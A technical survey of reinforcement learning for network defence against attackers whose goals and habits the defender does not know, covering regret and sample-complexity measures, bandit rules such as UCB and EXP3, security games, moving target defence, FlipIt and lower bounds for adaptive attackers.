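# Reinforcement learning with limited prior knowledge of the adversary: sample efficiency and safety

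## The defender's learning problem and what it does not know

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program to act through trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and comes to favour actions that have scored well. In security applications, the program is a defender whose score depends partly on an attacker, such as an intruder in a computer network. The defender starts with no information about the attacker's aims and habits and has to learn them from the attacks. This can take a great many attacks, and some of the defences it tries along the way will be bad.

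In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) set up a small office network of eight machines: two public web servers, a time server, a database, an internal web server and three PCs. Every five seconds the defender can isolate a machine, reboot it, increase its logging, plant a decoy on it (such as a fake login service) or wait. For each machine, the defender sees only the number of new security alerts, whether the machine is up, whether a decoy is running there and whether anything has triggered a trap. It never directly observes whether the attacker has compromised a machine.

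In the intrusion that Du and Kiekintveld trace, the attacker enters a public web server through a flaw in its WordPress software, and the defender's alert count for that server rises by one. The attacker then guesses a weak password on the time server, takes full control of it by rewriting a maintenance script, finds the database password there and copies the tables. Meanwhile, an administrator's health check produces a port scan that looks just like reconnaissance, and a backup job opens the same kind of remote session as the attacker's. Isolating the web server after that single alert would have stopped the theft, but it would also have cut off everyone using the site.

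The right response also depends on the attacker. One of the two scripted attackers in this network abandons a machine at the first sign of a decoy, while the other tolerates suspicious signs if the target looks valuable. A decoy is enough to stop the cautious attacker, and isolating machines would only annoy users. The opportunistic attacker may continue despite the decoy, in which case the defender has to isolate machines. The defender does not know which attacker it faces.

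### The formal model

The *state* is the full condition of the network at one moment, including which machines the attacker controls. An *observation* is the part of the state that the defender sees, here the alerts and status flags. The *action* is the defender's choice from its list of five. The *reward* is the number the defender receives after each action. Du and Kiekintveld subtract points both when the attacker advances and when the defender disrupts users, but the defender receives only the total, so it cannot tell which of the two lowered it.

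A *policy* is a rule that maps what the defender has observed to an action, or to a probability for each action. An *episode* is one complete run of the interaction, and the *horizon* is the number of steps in an episode, which here is 100, or a little over eight minutes. *Exploration* means choosing an action to learn its effect rather than because it looks best now, such as isolating the time server to see whether the alerts stop.

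Whoever sets the reward values decides how bad a compromised host is compared with the interruption caused by restoring one. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop of 25 specialists, gives a typical scheme: −2 when a host is compromised, −1 for restoring a host, and +0.1 for leaving things alone.

The basic model is the *Markov decision process*, the tuple (S, A, P, R, γ). When the defender takes action a in state s, the network moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the defender receives a reward from R. The defender tries to maximise the sum of future rewards, with each step of delay multiplying a reward's weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action.

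The *partially observable* form, (S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ), adds Ω and O. The defender receives an observation o from the set Ω with probability O(o | s, a) instead of the state, so it needs some memory of past observations. *Ask the Expert* (2026) uses this form for intrusion response, with alerts that arrive late and indicate the consequences of a compromise rather than the attacker's location.

Both tuples include the attacker only as part of P, along with the users and the machines. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, objected that this treats every other agent as a fixed part of the environment. If the attacker changes its habits, P changes, and the model cannot represent that change. Littman instead used the *Markov game*, which Shapley had introduced in game theory, as Farina (2024) notes in *Topics in Multiagent Learning*. Tian, Wang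 and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, write it as (S, A, B, P, r, H). In each of H steps, the defender picks an action from A while the attacker picks one from B, and the two choices together determine the payoff r and the probabilities P of the next state. With a single state and a single step per episode, this is an ordinary repeated game.

*CSLE* (2026) describes a platform for training such defenders and gives about the smallest useful example. Its game has three states: no intrusion, intrusion under way, and game over. The attacker decides when to begin and when to stop, and it sees everything, including the defender's observations. The defender must rely on measurements whose distribution shifts once an intrusion starts. If the attacker's strategy is fixed, the same task becomes a partially observable decision process.

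Write V(μ, ν) for the defender's expected total reward in an episode when it follows policy μ and the attacker follows policy ν. The *best response* to ν is the μ that makes V(μ, ν) largest. The *minimax value* is the result that the defender can secure even against the worst attacker the game allows:

v = max over μ of [ min over ν of V(μ, ν) ]

In a *zero-sum* game, the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. This is the worst case for the defender, but real intruders need not fit it. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026), the attacker's reward consists of all the defender's penalties except the one for restoring a machine. That exclusion seems sensible, since an intruder doesn't benefit from the repair itself.

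### What the defender may lack, and what it sees afterwards

"Unknown attacker" can mean several things. The defender may not know the attacker's possible actions, the set B. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense* adds attacker actions to a standard simulated network without any known strategy for using them well. The defender may also not know how many targets the attacker can strike. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, study attackers for whom this number can change each round and is hidden from the defender when it chooses its action.

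The defender may also not know the attacker's *payoffs*. Much of the theory here uses a one-step model, the Stackelberg security game. The defender makes a *commitment*, a randomised defence that the attacker can observe before choosing its attack, and the attacker plays its best response. Suppose an unguarded database is worth 0.8 to the attacker, an unguarded web server 0.4, and a guarded target nothing. If the defender guards the database with probability w and the web server with probability 1 − w, the attacker's expected payoff is 0.8(1 − w) from attacking the database and 0.4w from attacking the server. These are equal at w = 2/3, so the attacker chooses the database when w is below 2/3 and the web server when w is above it. A defender that does not know the two payoffs does not know this threshold.

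A defender may also face several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs, without knowing how common each type is. For example, it might know what data thieves and vandals want but not how many of each to expect. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) studies this case. In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026) assume that the defender does not know the payoffs either. They call the usual assumption that it does unreasonable in practice, because the defender would have to know which targets every possible malicious attacker prefers.

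The defender also does not know the attacker's *current policy*. In a one-step game, the attacker's payoffs and the defender's commitment determine what a perfectly rational attacker will do, except when there are ties. They are not enough to determine its behaviour over many steps, or when the attacker follows habit. The two attackers in the office network follow a script and do not maximise anything.

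Last, the attacker may or may not *adapt*. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, call an attacker *oblivious* if the loss in each round depends only on the defender's action in that round, and *adaptive* if it can depend on everything the defender has done so far. An attacker with memory m falls in between, responding to the current action and the m before it. Whether an attacker is oblivious depends on what counts as a round. The cautious attacker in the office network reacts to decoys within an episode but starts every episode with the same script, so it is oblivious if each round is a whole episode.

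*Feedback* is what the defender sees after the encounter, and it can vary independently of what the defender knew beforehand. With *bandit feedback*, the poorest kind, the defender learns only its own loss. With *action feedback* it also sees which attack the attacker chose, and with *type feedback* it sees the attacker's type as well. Tian and colleagues make a similar distinction for Markov games, calling a game "informed" if the defender sees the attacker's actions and "unknown" if it sees only states and payoffs. The defender starts without P in both cases, so "unknown" refers only to what it observes.

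How much a defender can learn from the same feedback depends on its prior knowledge. If it already knows every attacker type's payoffs, then once it learns the type, it can infer how that attacker would have responded to any other commitment and what loss would have followed. Without the payoffs, it can't infer either from the type alone. The cells below show what a defender can work out from each combination of feedback and prior knowledge.

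| The defender lacks | It sees only its own loss | It also sees the attack chosen | It also sees the attacker's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| The possible attacks | A new attack looks like bad luck | An attack joins the list at its first use | The same, with a separate list for each type |
| The payoffs | Which defences cost more, without the reason | If the attacker is rational, someone preferred this attack under this defence | Which type had that preference |
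| The mix of types | The average cost of a defence over the whole mix | Frequencies of attacks, which several mixes may fit | The mix itself, by counting |
| The current policy | The average result against it | Samples of what the attacker does | Samples sorted by type |
| Whether the attacker adapts | Drift in the cost of a repeated defence | Drift in the attacks on a repeated defence | Whether one type has changed or the mix has |

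The defender may also get more feedback in training than in use. Du and Kiekintveld's test network reveals the attacker's actions and targets during training, so that the predictions of an *opponent model* (a learned predictor of the attacker's behaviour) can be checked against them. After training, the defender has to rely on alerts. *Ask the Expert* withholds the attacker's internal state and plans both in training and in use.

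### Measuring how well it learns

*Sample efficiency* is how few interactions a method needs to reach a stated level of performance. To make this precise, take an attacker that never changes, so that one policy is best for good. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, define the gap Δₖ as the expected return of the best policy minus the expected return of the policy that the learner uses in episode k. *Regret* after T episodes adds up the gaps:

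R(T) = Σ Δₖ, for k = 1 to T

*Sample complexity* counts episodes instead. Let N(ε) be the number of episodes in which Δₖ exceeds ε. A "probably approximately correct", or PAC, guarantee has the form

Pr[ N(ε) > F ] ≤ δ

where F grows at most polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions, the horizon, 1/ε and log(1/δ). In words: with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner falls short of the best policy by more than ε in at most F episodes.

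Neither regret nor the PAC error count measures safety. Suppose returns run from 0 to 100 and a defender plays 1,000 episodes. If it plays perfectly in 999 episodes and loses everything in one, its regret is 100. Its regret is also 100 if it falls 0.1 short in every episode, but no network owner would consider the two records equal. Counting the episodes that fall more than ε = 0.05 short ranks them in the wrong order, since the record with the catastrophe has one error and the harmless record has 1,000. Raising ε to 1 corrects the order, but then losing the network counts the same as falling 1.1 short. PAC guarantees also don't limit shortfalls smaller than ε. Dann and colleagues point out that a learner may stay ε/2 short forever, and that many algorithms do something similar because they stop learning once they have a policy within ε of optimal.

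Disasters can also go unnoticed because Δₖ compares expected returns. A policy that does very well on average but ruins the network once in ten thousand runs has a small gap, even in the episode where it ruins the network.

Once the attacker changes from episode to episode, no single policy need be best throughout, and regret needs another benchmark. Tian and colleagues give two, with μₖ and νₖ for the policies that defender and attacker use in episode k:

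Regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight = max over μ of Σ [ V(μ, νₖ) − V(μₖ, νₖ) ]

Regret against the minimax value = Σ [ v − V(μₖ, νₖ) ]

The minimax benchmark is never the harder one, since a minimax policy earns at least v against any attacker. A defender can meet it while failing to exploit a clumsy attacker's mistakes. For commitments, Bollini and colleagues define regret as T times the payoff of the best commitment, minus the expected total payoff of the commitments the defender made.

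An adaptive attacker spoils the comparison with hindsight. That sum asks how another policy would have done against the attacks that actually came, although a different defence might have drawn different attacks. Arora and colleagues describe how to game it. Suppose some action always provokes the attacker into a next round in which every possible defence suffers the maximum loss. A defender that keeps repeating the action has almost no regret, because all the alternatives look equally bad. Their replacement, *policy regret*, lets the attacker react to the alternative as well. With fₜ for the loss in round t and X₁, X₂, … for the defender's actual actions, it is

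E[ Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) ] − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y)

where y is a single action that the defender could have played from the start. For an oblivious attacker this equals ordinary regret.

### Where the learning takes place

The time an interaction takes depends on where the defender trains. A million actions at five-second intervals take 58 days on one copy of the office network, and Du and Kiekintveld estimate that standard methods need millions of interactions.

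A *simulator* is an abstract software model of a network, cheap to run and easy to reset. Hicks and colleagues describe it as the standard place to train, given that learners make mistakes and real networks matter to someone, though what works in a simulator may fail outside it. An *emulated network* consists of real software on test machines with scripted users. In the office network the web servers, the database and the attack code are genuine, and isolating a machine really does drop its traffic, but the people at the PCs are scripts. A *production network* has real users and real attackers, and trial actions there do real damage. (Du and Kiekintveld call their emulated network "operational", which a reader could easily take to mean production.)

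How much the defender knows about the attacker also depends on the training environment. In a simulator or an emulated network, someone wrote the attacker, so the designer's beliefs about attackers enter the training even if the defender doesn't receive them as input. Hicks and colleagues also warn against simulators that give the defender "magic" observations, such as a flag that lists a host as compromised, which no monitoring tool could reliably supply.

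Even the episode is partly a laboratory convenience. Researchers can reset a simulator on command, and Du and Kiekintveld can restore their machines from snapshots, but a production network keeps running. Hicks and colleagues note that some attackers gain access months or years before they act, and a defender that trains on eight-minute episodes cannot learn about such long delays.

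## How many attacks it takes to compare two defences

In the simplest case, every attack is a separate one-step encounter, and the defender has two defences to choose from. One lets through 5% of attacks and the other 4%, but the defender doesn't know either figure. It could use each defence on n attacks and compare the breaches. By convention, n should be large enough that a real difference of this size shows up 80% of the time, while two equally good defences appear to differ only 5% of the time. For breach rates p and q, this takes about

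n = 7.85 × [ p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) ] / (p − q)²

attacks on each defence, where the 7.85 comes from the 80% and the 5%. For breach rates of 5% and 4%, n is about 6,700. About 600 of the 13,400 attacks succeed, so the defender pays for its sample in breaches.

Most of these 600 breaches would have happened anyway, since the better defence alone would have let through about 540 of the 13,400 attacks. The comparison added fewer than 70. Regret includes only the added breaches, though the network's owner suffers all 600.

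The gap between the two rates matters most, because the formula divides by its square. To tell 5% from 1%, the defender needs only about 280 attacks on each defence and suffers about 17 breaches. To tell 5% from 4.5%, it needs about 28,400 on each and suffers some 2,700. At ten attacks a day, the original comparison would take more than three and a half years, and the attackers would have to keep the same habits throughout.

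### Choosing while learning

A fixed test uses the worse defence for half of the attacks, even if the difference is obvious early on. The defender can instead shift towards the better defence as results come in. This is the *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines and sees only the payout of the one he plays. A good rule for choosing a defence depends on what the defender can assume about the attacker.

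Suppose first that the attacker has fixed habits, so that each defence has a constant breach rate. Under the *upper-confidence-bound* rule (UCB), the defender treats each defence as if it were as good as the data plausibly allow. If the defender has used defence d on n_d of the first t attacks and observed a breach rate of r_d, it computes

r_d − √(2 ln t / n_d)

and uses the defence with the lowest result. (The name comes from problems with rewards, where the optimistic end is the upper one.) A defence gets another trial if it has worked well or if it has had few trials so far.

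The guarantee follows from the width of the margin. The true breach rate almost always lies within √(2 ln t / n_d) of r_d. A defence that is worse than the best by Δ can then have the lowest result only while its margin is at least Δ/2, which means while n_d is at most 8 ln t / Δ². Each of those uses costs Δ extra breaches on average. After T attacks, therefore,

expected regret ≤ Σ 8 ln T / Δ_d + a constant

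where the sum runs over the defences that are not the best.

UCB can fail badly against an attacker without fixed habits, because UCB's choices are predictable. An attacker that knows the rule and has seen the results can work out which defence comes next. If each of two defences stops exactly the attacks that the other misses, this attacker gets through every time. Always using the better of the two defences would have stopped at least half of the same attacks, so UCB's regret over T attacks is at least T/2.

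The *exponential-weights* rule EXP3 avoids this by choosing at random. The defender keeps an estimate L_d of the total loss that each defence would have suffered so far, and picks defence d with a probability proportional to exp(−η L_d), where η sets how fast it reacts. It sees only the loss of the defence it used, so it divides that loss by the probability with which it chose that defence and adds the result to L_d. A defence that it picks one time in ten has each of its losses counted ten times over, which makes the estimates correct on average. With K defences and η = √(2 ln K / (K T)),

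expected regret ≤ √(2 T K ln K)

The attacker may choose any attack, even in response to the defender's earlier choices. The defender's results are still compared with those of a single defence against the attacks that actually came, so the comparison has the weakness that Arora and colleagues pointed out for adaptive attackers.

The weaker assumption gives the defender a weaker guarantee, because EXP3's bound on extra breaches grows with √T, much faster than the ln T in UCB's bound. With breach rates of 25% and 5%, UCB's bound is about 550 extra breaches after a million attacks and about 740 after 100 million. Over the same range, EXP3's bound rises from about 1,670 to about 16,700.

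For 5% against 4%, however, UCB's bound after a million attacks is about 11,000 extra breaches, which is useless because using the worse defence every time would cause only 10,000. EXP3's bound is still 1,670, since it does not depend on the gap, and UCB's becomes smaller only after about 76 million attacks. These bounds are guarantees, not predictions of performance. UCB's margin has to work for any losses between 0 and 1, and a narrower one would be enough for breaches this rare. Still, when two defences are nearly equal, assuming that the attacker has fixed habits may not help the defender much.

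### What the defender sees of each attack

A defender that sees how an attack worked can learn more than whether its defence held. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, studied a defender that initially knows of no weaknesses and discovers each one only when an attacker uses it. They asked whether it could do as well as a defender that had studied the whole system in advance.

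Their model is a graph. Each vertex is a state of the system, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and each edge is a step the attacker can take from one state to another. An attack is a path from a start vertex, and the attacker collects a reward at every vertex it visits. The defender divides a fixed budget B among the edges. If it spends d(e) on edge e, the attacker pays d(e)/w(e) to cross that edge, where w(e) is the edge's *attack surface*, a measure of how hard the edge is to defend.

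In each round, the defender allocates its budget, the attacker sees the allocation and picks a path, and the defender then learns the path and the attack surfaces along it, but never the rewards. The defender uses a rule related to EXP3. Whenever an attack uses an edge, the defender multiplies that edge's weight by a factor greater than 1, and it divides the budget in proportion to the weights. Edges with a small attack surface gain more weight, because spending there raises the attacker's costs more. The factor shrinks towards 1 over time so that the defender doesn't overreact to the latest attack.

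The benchmark is the best fixed allocation, chosen by someone with complete knowledge of the system. With |E| edges, the attacker's average profit per attack exceeds its profit against that benchmark by at most

B √( ln|E| / 2T ) + B ( ln|E| + the mean of 1/w ) / T

For a system with 100 edges, this is about 5% of the budget after 1,000 attacks. The figure depends on the number of edges only through its logarithm. Because the defender has seen the path, it can calculate what any other allocation would have cost the attacker, whereas EXP3 has to try a defence to learn its loss. With 100 options, the main term of EXP3's bound is 20 times as large.

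Barth and colleagues prove a similar result for the attacker's return, its total reward divided by its total cost. After enough attacks, the return against the learning defender is less than 1 + α times the return against any fixed allocation. They say in their introduction that this takes on the order of 1/α attacks, but their theorem requires on the order of 1/α², so halving a small α roughly quadruples the number of attacks needed.

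No learning rule could do much better in general. Barth and colleagues consider an attacker that tosses a coin to choose between two identical edges. Past attacks don't help predict the next one, so the defender can impose at most half of the maximum cost on average. By chance, one edge will be attacked more often than the other, by a margin on the order of √T attacks, and a defender with hindsight would have put the whole budget on that edge.

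A defender that plans ahead can also do much worse than the benchmark if it misjudges what the attacker wants. Suppose the start vertex leads to N targets, only one of which is valuable, and the defender doesn't know which one. If the defender spreads its budget evenly, the attacker's return is N times what it would be under the best defence. The learning defender finds the valuable target by watching where the attacks go.

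Among the conditions for this result, Barth and colleagues stress that no single attack can be catastrophic and that the defender must be able to move its budget between edges without penalty. The first condition is essential because the defender spends nothing on an edge until an attack has used it, so the first attack through any weakness meets no resistance there. The defender must also be able to reconstruct the attacker's path after an attack.

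I think the measure of success is a bigger limitation than any of these.

The model does not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. The defender's spending makes an attack more expensive, but the attacker still collects its full reward. The theorems therefore bound how attractive the system is to attackers, not how much the defender loses.

At the other extreme, the defender sees only a score for its own action. Zhu, Hu and Liu (2014) designed two algorithms for this situation, using Heartbleed as their example. Hammar (2021) explains both in a set of slides, *Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Adaptive Cyber Defense against Heartbleed*. Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A client could send a server a short message with a false length, and the server would send back that many bytes from its memory, sometimes including passwords or keys. The defender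 can monitor some pages of memory and detect reads that run into them, but monitoring slows the server down.

The first algorithm uses only the last two rounds. The defender usually repeats whichever of its last two actions scored better, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random. The attacker also repeats its last action most of the time and occasionally changes it, by a method unknown to the defender. If both sides' exploration rates fall to zero over time, the probability that the defender is playing a best response to the attacker's current action tends to 1.

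The second algorithm is for an attacker that keeps exploring. A best response to such an attacker may be out of date by the next round, so the defender records the worst score each action has ever received. Apart from occasional random trials, it uses the action whose worst score is least bad. Once it has tried every action against every attack, the record contains the true worst cases, and the actions it prefers are the minimax ones.

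This is minimax over single actions, which can guarantee much less than a randomised policy. If each of two defences stops exactly the attacks that the other misses, both have the same worst case and the record can't be used to rank them. Choosing between them with equal probability would stop any attack with probability one half.

Both results concern the limit of endless play. In *On convergence rates of game theoretic reinforcement learning algorithms*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) later worked out how fast the two-round rule converges when every player follows it. With N players, the distribution of play comes within δ of its limit after the order of 1/δ^(N+1) rounds, so for one attacker and one defender, halving δ takes eight times as many rounds. This bound also includes a constant multiplier. With two actions on each side, one factor in their estimate of that constant is 16²⁰, or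 about 10²⁴, so the bound doesn't indicate how long a real defender would need.

Hammar also objects that the attacker in the 2014 model isn't strategic, that the system never changes and that the analysis is purely abstract. In *A co-design adaptive defense scheme with bounded security damages against Heartbleed-like attacks*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2021) adapt UCB to attackers with a fixed distribution of read lengths. They note that a Heartbleed attack typically takes hundreds of thousands of requests and can last for hours, so a defender can learn a lot within one attack, though any request that gets through may leak a password.

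### Costly changes and hidden attacks

Replacing a database or moving a service takes work and may interrupt users, but none of these rules accounts for this switching cost. *Learning Effective Strategies for Moving Target Defense with Switching Costs* (Viswanathan, Bose and Paruchuri, 2023) includes it. In a *moving target defence*, the defender switches between several working configurations of a system, so that what an attacker learns about one soon goes out of date. A web application with two possible databases and two possible programming languages could have up to four configurations. In the paper's model, the defender knows the cost of each switch beforehand, and the attacker sees which configurations the defender has used.

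Their first algorithm, FPL-MTD, needs no knowledge of the vulnerabilities or the attackers. It keeps an estimate of each configuration's average reward, perturbs every estimate by a random amount, subtracts the cost of switching and picks the configuration with the highest result. With a small probability (0.7% in the tests), it picks a configuration at random instead. As in EXP3, it divides each observed reward by the probability of picking the configuration that produced it. That probability has no simple formula, so the algorithm repeatedly simulates its choice until the same configuration comes up again, and uses the number of attempts as an estimate of one divided by the probability.

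The second algorithm, FPL-MaxMin, is for a defender that knows the vulnerabilities and the mix of attacker types, and sees who attacked and how. It estimates how much damage each type of attacker does through each vulnerability. It then scores a configuration by the damage from its worst vulnerability for each type, weighted by how common the type is. Configurations may share a vulnerability, so an attack that exploits it in one also improves the estimates for the others.

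Viswanathan and colleagues do not prove a regret bound for either algorithm. Without switching costs, EXP3 and similar rules have regret of order √T over T rounds. With switching costs, ordinary regret is misleading because it adds a cost to the benchmark whenever the defender's previous configuration was different, even though a defender that kept one configuration throughout would never switch. Policy regret corrects this, but Arora and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee less than linear policy regret against an attacker that may react to the entire past. The most a defender can lose is also linear in T, so these bounds can't be used to rank the algorithms, which have to be compared by testing.

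The tests used vulnerability scores from the US National Vulnerability Database. In a small problem with four configurations, no algorithm won against every attacker. A method with complete knowledge of both sides' rewards did poorly because it switched configurations about 500 times in 1,000 rounds. The larger tests covered 20 generated problems, each with 10 to 20 configurations and 500 to 800 vulnerabilities. On these problems, both new algorithms performed about as well as the method with complete knowledge over 1,000 rounds.

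Viswanathan and colleagues measured performance as the improvement over choosing configurations at random. Against an attacker that best-responds to how often the defender has used each configuration, FPL-MTD's improvement was 2.2 times that of Zhu, Hu and Liu's method and 1.7 times that of a version of EXP3 for switching costs. That is strong for a defender with so little information, but some of the advantage may come from how the test handled switching costs. FPL-MTD accounts for the cost before choosing a configuration, while for the rival methods it was only included in the score afterwards. The complete-knowledge method isn't a true upper bound on performance, because it treats a repeated game as a single round.

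Viswanathan and colleagues also acknowledge that in the early rounds, before the defender has useful estimates, switching costs dominate its choice. It may therefore stay in a bad configuration and suffer more attacks. They suggest more random exploration at the start, which would increase those costs.

The defenders discussed so far knew when an attack took place, but the defender in the game *FlipIt* doesn't. Van Dijk and colleagues introduced the game as a model of long, stealthy intrusions. Two players compete for one resource, such as a password or a server, and either can take control at any moment by paying a fee. Neither sees the other's moves as they happen, so a defender might reset a password every month without knowing whether anyone had stolen it. The defender's payoff is the time it spends in control minus the fees it pays.

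*QFlip* (Oakley and Oprea, 2019) applied Q-learning to this game. *Q-learning* keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation and corrects the entries after every step. Here the defender can move or wait. When it moves, it finds out when the attacker last moved. The situation is the time since the attacker's last known move, the time since the defender's own last move, or both. Waiting scores zero, a move while already in control loses the fee, and a move that regains control earns a fixed reward.

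Against an attacker that moves at regular intervals, the best reply is to move immediately afterwards. Oakley and Oprea prove that the defender eventually learns this if it ignores future rewards and the fee is less than the interval. In their simulations with an attacker that moved every 50 time steps, the defender came close to the best possible payoff after 8,000 steps (about 160 attacker moves) with little exploration and 64,000 steps (about 1,280 moves) with a lot. Exploration was wasteful because the attacker was perfectly regular, so the defender learned nothing new from repeating a trial in the same situation. When the defender also counted future rewards, however, 19 of 50 runs without exploration settled on a clearly inferior policy, compared with none at the highest exploration rate.

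The defender took longer to learn against irregular attackers. Against one that moved at random, on average every 100 steps, it learned quickly, in about 16,000 steps, when its fee was low. A high fee makes long waits optimal (389 steps for a fee of 90, compared with 53 for a fee of 10), and the defender has to try many waiting times to discover this. Oakley and Oprea ran these cases for up to 4.1 million steps, or about 41,000 attacker moves.

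Q-learning also did better than Greedy, an older strategy that requires the exact distribution of the attacker's intervals. Q-learning's average payoff was 5% to 50% higher against regular attackers for most fees, because Greedy sometimes stops playing after an early calculation. However, the learner's reward was set using the attacker's average interval, which Oakley and Oprea calculated in advance. They say that a defender could estimate it from early play.

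In the tests against regular and random attackers, the researchers also chose which time the defender should track. Against the regular attacker, it tracked the time since the attacker's last move. Against the random one, it tracked the time since the defender's own last move. A defender that doesn't know which kind it faces has to track both. The table then has a row for every pair of times, so the defender visits each row less often and takes much longer to learn. Against two further kinds of attacker, the defender that tracked both came within 0.01 of the best single choice after 10 million steps.

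## Attackers that adapt over many steps

If the attacker never changes its policy, the defender can treat it as part of the network. Suppose that in state s the attacker picks action b with probability ν(b | s). When the defender takes action a, the next state is s′ with probability

P_ν(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b ν(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

This is an ordinary Markov decision process, for which Tian and colleagues report that the best methods have regret of order √(H³SAK) over K episodes, leaving out logarithmic factors. H is the horizon, S the number of possible states at each step and A the number of defender actions. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. In a game with 20 steps, two states and two actions, the average regret per episode falls to a tenth of the maximum return after about 8,000 episodes, ignoring constants. At 500 seconds per episode, as in the office network, 8,000 episodes take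 about 46 days.

The attacker's choice must depend only on the current state and step. An attacker that gives up after noticing a decoy meets this condition if the state records whether it has noticed one. Otherwise its behaviour depends on something the model leaves out.

### Changes between episodes

Now let the attacker pick a new policy before every episode, and suppose the defender sees states and rewards but not the attacker's actions. Tian and colleagues proved that there are games in which every learning algorithm has, against some sequence of attacker policies,

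regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight ≥ c · min( √(2^H K), K )

where c is a constant. As long as K is below 2^H, the minimum is K. The regret then grows in proportion to the number of episodes, so the defender's average result need not get any closer to the benchmark.

The game in the proof is small and works like a combination lock. At each step, the network is in state 0 or state 1, the defender picks action 0 or action 1, and the attacker has four actions to choose from. The combination X is a secret list with one instruction per step, either "match" (pick the action with the same number as the state) or "differ" (pick the other one). X stays the same throughout, but at the start of every episode the attacker draws a new random list Y, which makes one of the two states at each step good and the other bad.

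The first state is good or bad with equal probability. From a good state, the action that follows the instruction leads to the next good state, and the other action leads to the next bad one. From a bad state, both actions lead to the next bad state. The only reward comes at the end, when the defender receives 1 with probability 1/2 + ε in a good state and 1/2 − ε in a bad one. A defender that knows X reaches the good final state half the time and earns 1/2 on average. A defender with one wrong instruction always ends in the bad state and earns 1/2 − ε on average. The best policy depends only on X, so it is the same in every episode.

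The defender can't work out X one instruction at a time, because it never learns which states are good. Whatever it does, the next state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the states it visits carry no information about X. It can learn only from the final reward, which improves only if the whole list is right. The defender therefore faces a bandit problem with 2^H options, one of them slightly better than the rest. With N options, no rule can guarantee regret below the order of √(NK) once K exceeds N. Setting N = 2^H and ε = min(√(2^H/K), 1/4) gives the bound.

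An attacker with four actions can produce this lock exactly. Each of the defender's two actions can either keep the state's number or flip it, and each attacker action selects one of the four resulting combinations. The attacker chooses among them according to X and Y.

This attacker only reshuffles the good and bad states before each episode, without showing the defender the new arrangement. It doesn't react to the defender. If the arrangement stayed the same, the defender could map the whole lock in a few dozen episodes.

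If the defender makes 20 decisions in each 500-second episode, it needs 2^20 episodes (about a million), ignoring the constant, before its regret can start to level off. That many episodes would take about 16.6 years, and each additional decision per episode doubles the time.

### Settling for the minimax value

Tian and colleagues avoid this result by comparing the defender with the minimax value instead. In the lock, the attacker can always force the bad final state, so the minimax value is 1/2 − ε. Every policy earns at least that much, so the defender meets the benchmark without learning anything.

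In most games, reaching the minimax value does take learning. Their algorithm, V-OL, stores three things for each step and state: an estimate V of the return from there on, an average loss L(a) for each defender action, and the number of visits t. V starts at H, the highest possible return, and all actions start with equal probability. On each visit, the defender does the following:

1. It draws an action a from its current probabilities μ(a), and observes the reward r and the next state s′.
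2. It updates its estimate to (1 − α)V + α(r + V(s′) + β). The bonus β shrinks in proportion to 1/√t and keeps V from falling below the true minimax value.
3. It computes the loss H − r − V(s′), divides it by μ(a) plus a small number, and averages the result into L(a) with weight α. For the actions it didn't take, it averages in a zero.
4. It sets the new probabilities in proportion to exp(−η L(a)/α).

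The last two steps amount to running a version of EXP3 in every state, with V(s′) standing in for the rest of the episode.

The weight α is (GH + 1)/(GH + t), so a larger G makes the defender pay more attention to recent visits. Up to constants and logarithms, the regret against the minimax value is at most

√(G H⁵SAK) + KH/G + H²S

An earlier version, designed for self-play, used G = 1, which makes the second term KH. That is the most the defender could lose, so the bound is useless. A very large G makes the first term large. The best choice of G gives a bound of order H²(SA)^(1/3) K^(2/3) once K is large.

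V-OL's bound does not depend on B, the number of attacker actions. A more common method stores a value for every pair of defender and attacker actions, so the defender has to see the attacker's action to know which value to update. Tian and colleagues also analyse a method of this kind, whose bound is of order √(H⁵SABK). Ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound is lower than V-OL's only after H³SAB³ episodes. With 20 steps, 100 states, five defender actions and ten attacker actions, that is 4 billion episodes. V-OL's advantage is larger against several intruders who work together, because they count as one attacker with an action for every combination of their moves.

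V-OL's weakness is that its bound on average regret shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/K^(1/3) over K episodes. Reducing that bound to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many episodes, compared with 100 times as many under a √K bound on total regret.

In the game with 20 steps, two states and two actions, V-OL's bound reaches a tenth of the maximum return after about 32 million episodes. That is 4,000 times as many as for a fixed attacker, and more than 2^20, which is about a million. The bound improves on an exponential requirement only at longer horizons. With 40 steps, it takes about 256 million episodes to reach the same level, while 2^40 is about a trillion.

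A defender that aims only for the minimax benchmark can also miss chances to exploit an attacker's mistakes. In *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) give the example of a rock-paper-scissors player who plays rock in the first half of the games and paper in the second. The minimax strategy, which picks among all three moves at random, breaks even on average. Playing paper throughout would win half of the games and draw the rest. V-OL can still do better than the minimax value. Tian and colleagues show that if the attacker's errors would give a minimax defender a steady gain in every episode, V-OL eventually gains at least as much.

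### Seeing more of the attacker

Liu and colleagues proved that seeing the attacker's actions need not help the defender. Even when the defender sees every action, its regret against the best fixed policy can be of order min(K, 2^H), in a game with a handful of states and an attacker that never changes its policy. This attacker differs from the harmless fixed attacker above because its actions depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode.

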